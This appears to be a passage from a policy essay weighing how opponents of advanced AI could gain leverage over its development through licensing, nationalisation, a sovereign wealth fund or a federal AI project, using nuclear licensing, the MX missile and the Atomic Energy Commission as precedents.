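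Officials with the power to refuse a license may seldom use it, just as nuclear regulators rarely rejected a reactor outright. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois operate, but it reversed its decision later that year after further hearings. As at Seabrook, opponents gained more from the hearings and the delay than from the board's power to refuse a license. An AI license would give protesters little leverage if the agency dealt only with developers in private, so they would also need a right to see the evidence and challenge the decision.

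### Would public ownership help?

Hawley's bill would also require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight and consider options "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling only part of itself, so buying the whole company would cost far more. Congress would have to provide that money, and opponents of a takeover could refuse it.

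Sanders proposed a different kind of public ownership in June 2026, when he introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The bill text from his office would also require some companies to separate their AI business from the rest. If the fund received voting shares, it could oppose a company's plans at shareholder meetings. But the company would still pay for its own work, so Congress would have no yearly funding vote. The fund would also gain value as AI companies grew, which would give the government a reason not to slow them down.

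In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as humans. Congress would have to fund it, but if private companies could continue alongside it, refusing the money would stop only the government's share of the work. To have the leverage that opponents of the MX missile had, opponents of AI would need Congress to also ban private development, as it did for warheads in 1946, or buy out the companies.

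Such a project could be harder to refuse than the MX. During the Second World War, Congress voted most of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion without knowing what it was for, because the Army hid the money in broader budget lines and told only a few congressional leaders. An AI project might also be partly secret, making it hard for campaigners to find its budget line or explain to voters what was wrong with the project. A president could say that cutting the money would let China win, much as Reagan said that arms talks depended on the MX. The project would also create jobs and contracts in many districts.

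The cost of a federally funded AI project would help its opponents. Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure alone equal about four-fifths of the regular defense request for fiscal 2027. Budget worries helped end the Clinch River reactor and the Texas collider, whose prices were a tiny fraction of that amount. But Congress could pay for much of an AI project at once through reconciliation, which would leave opponents fewer votes to contest.

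Licensing therefore looks safer for campaigners, because it lets officials refuse a project without making the government its owner. But the licensing body should not also promote the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for two decades, and critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the nuclear industry. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave reactor licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
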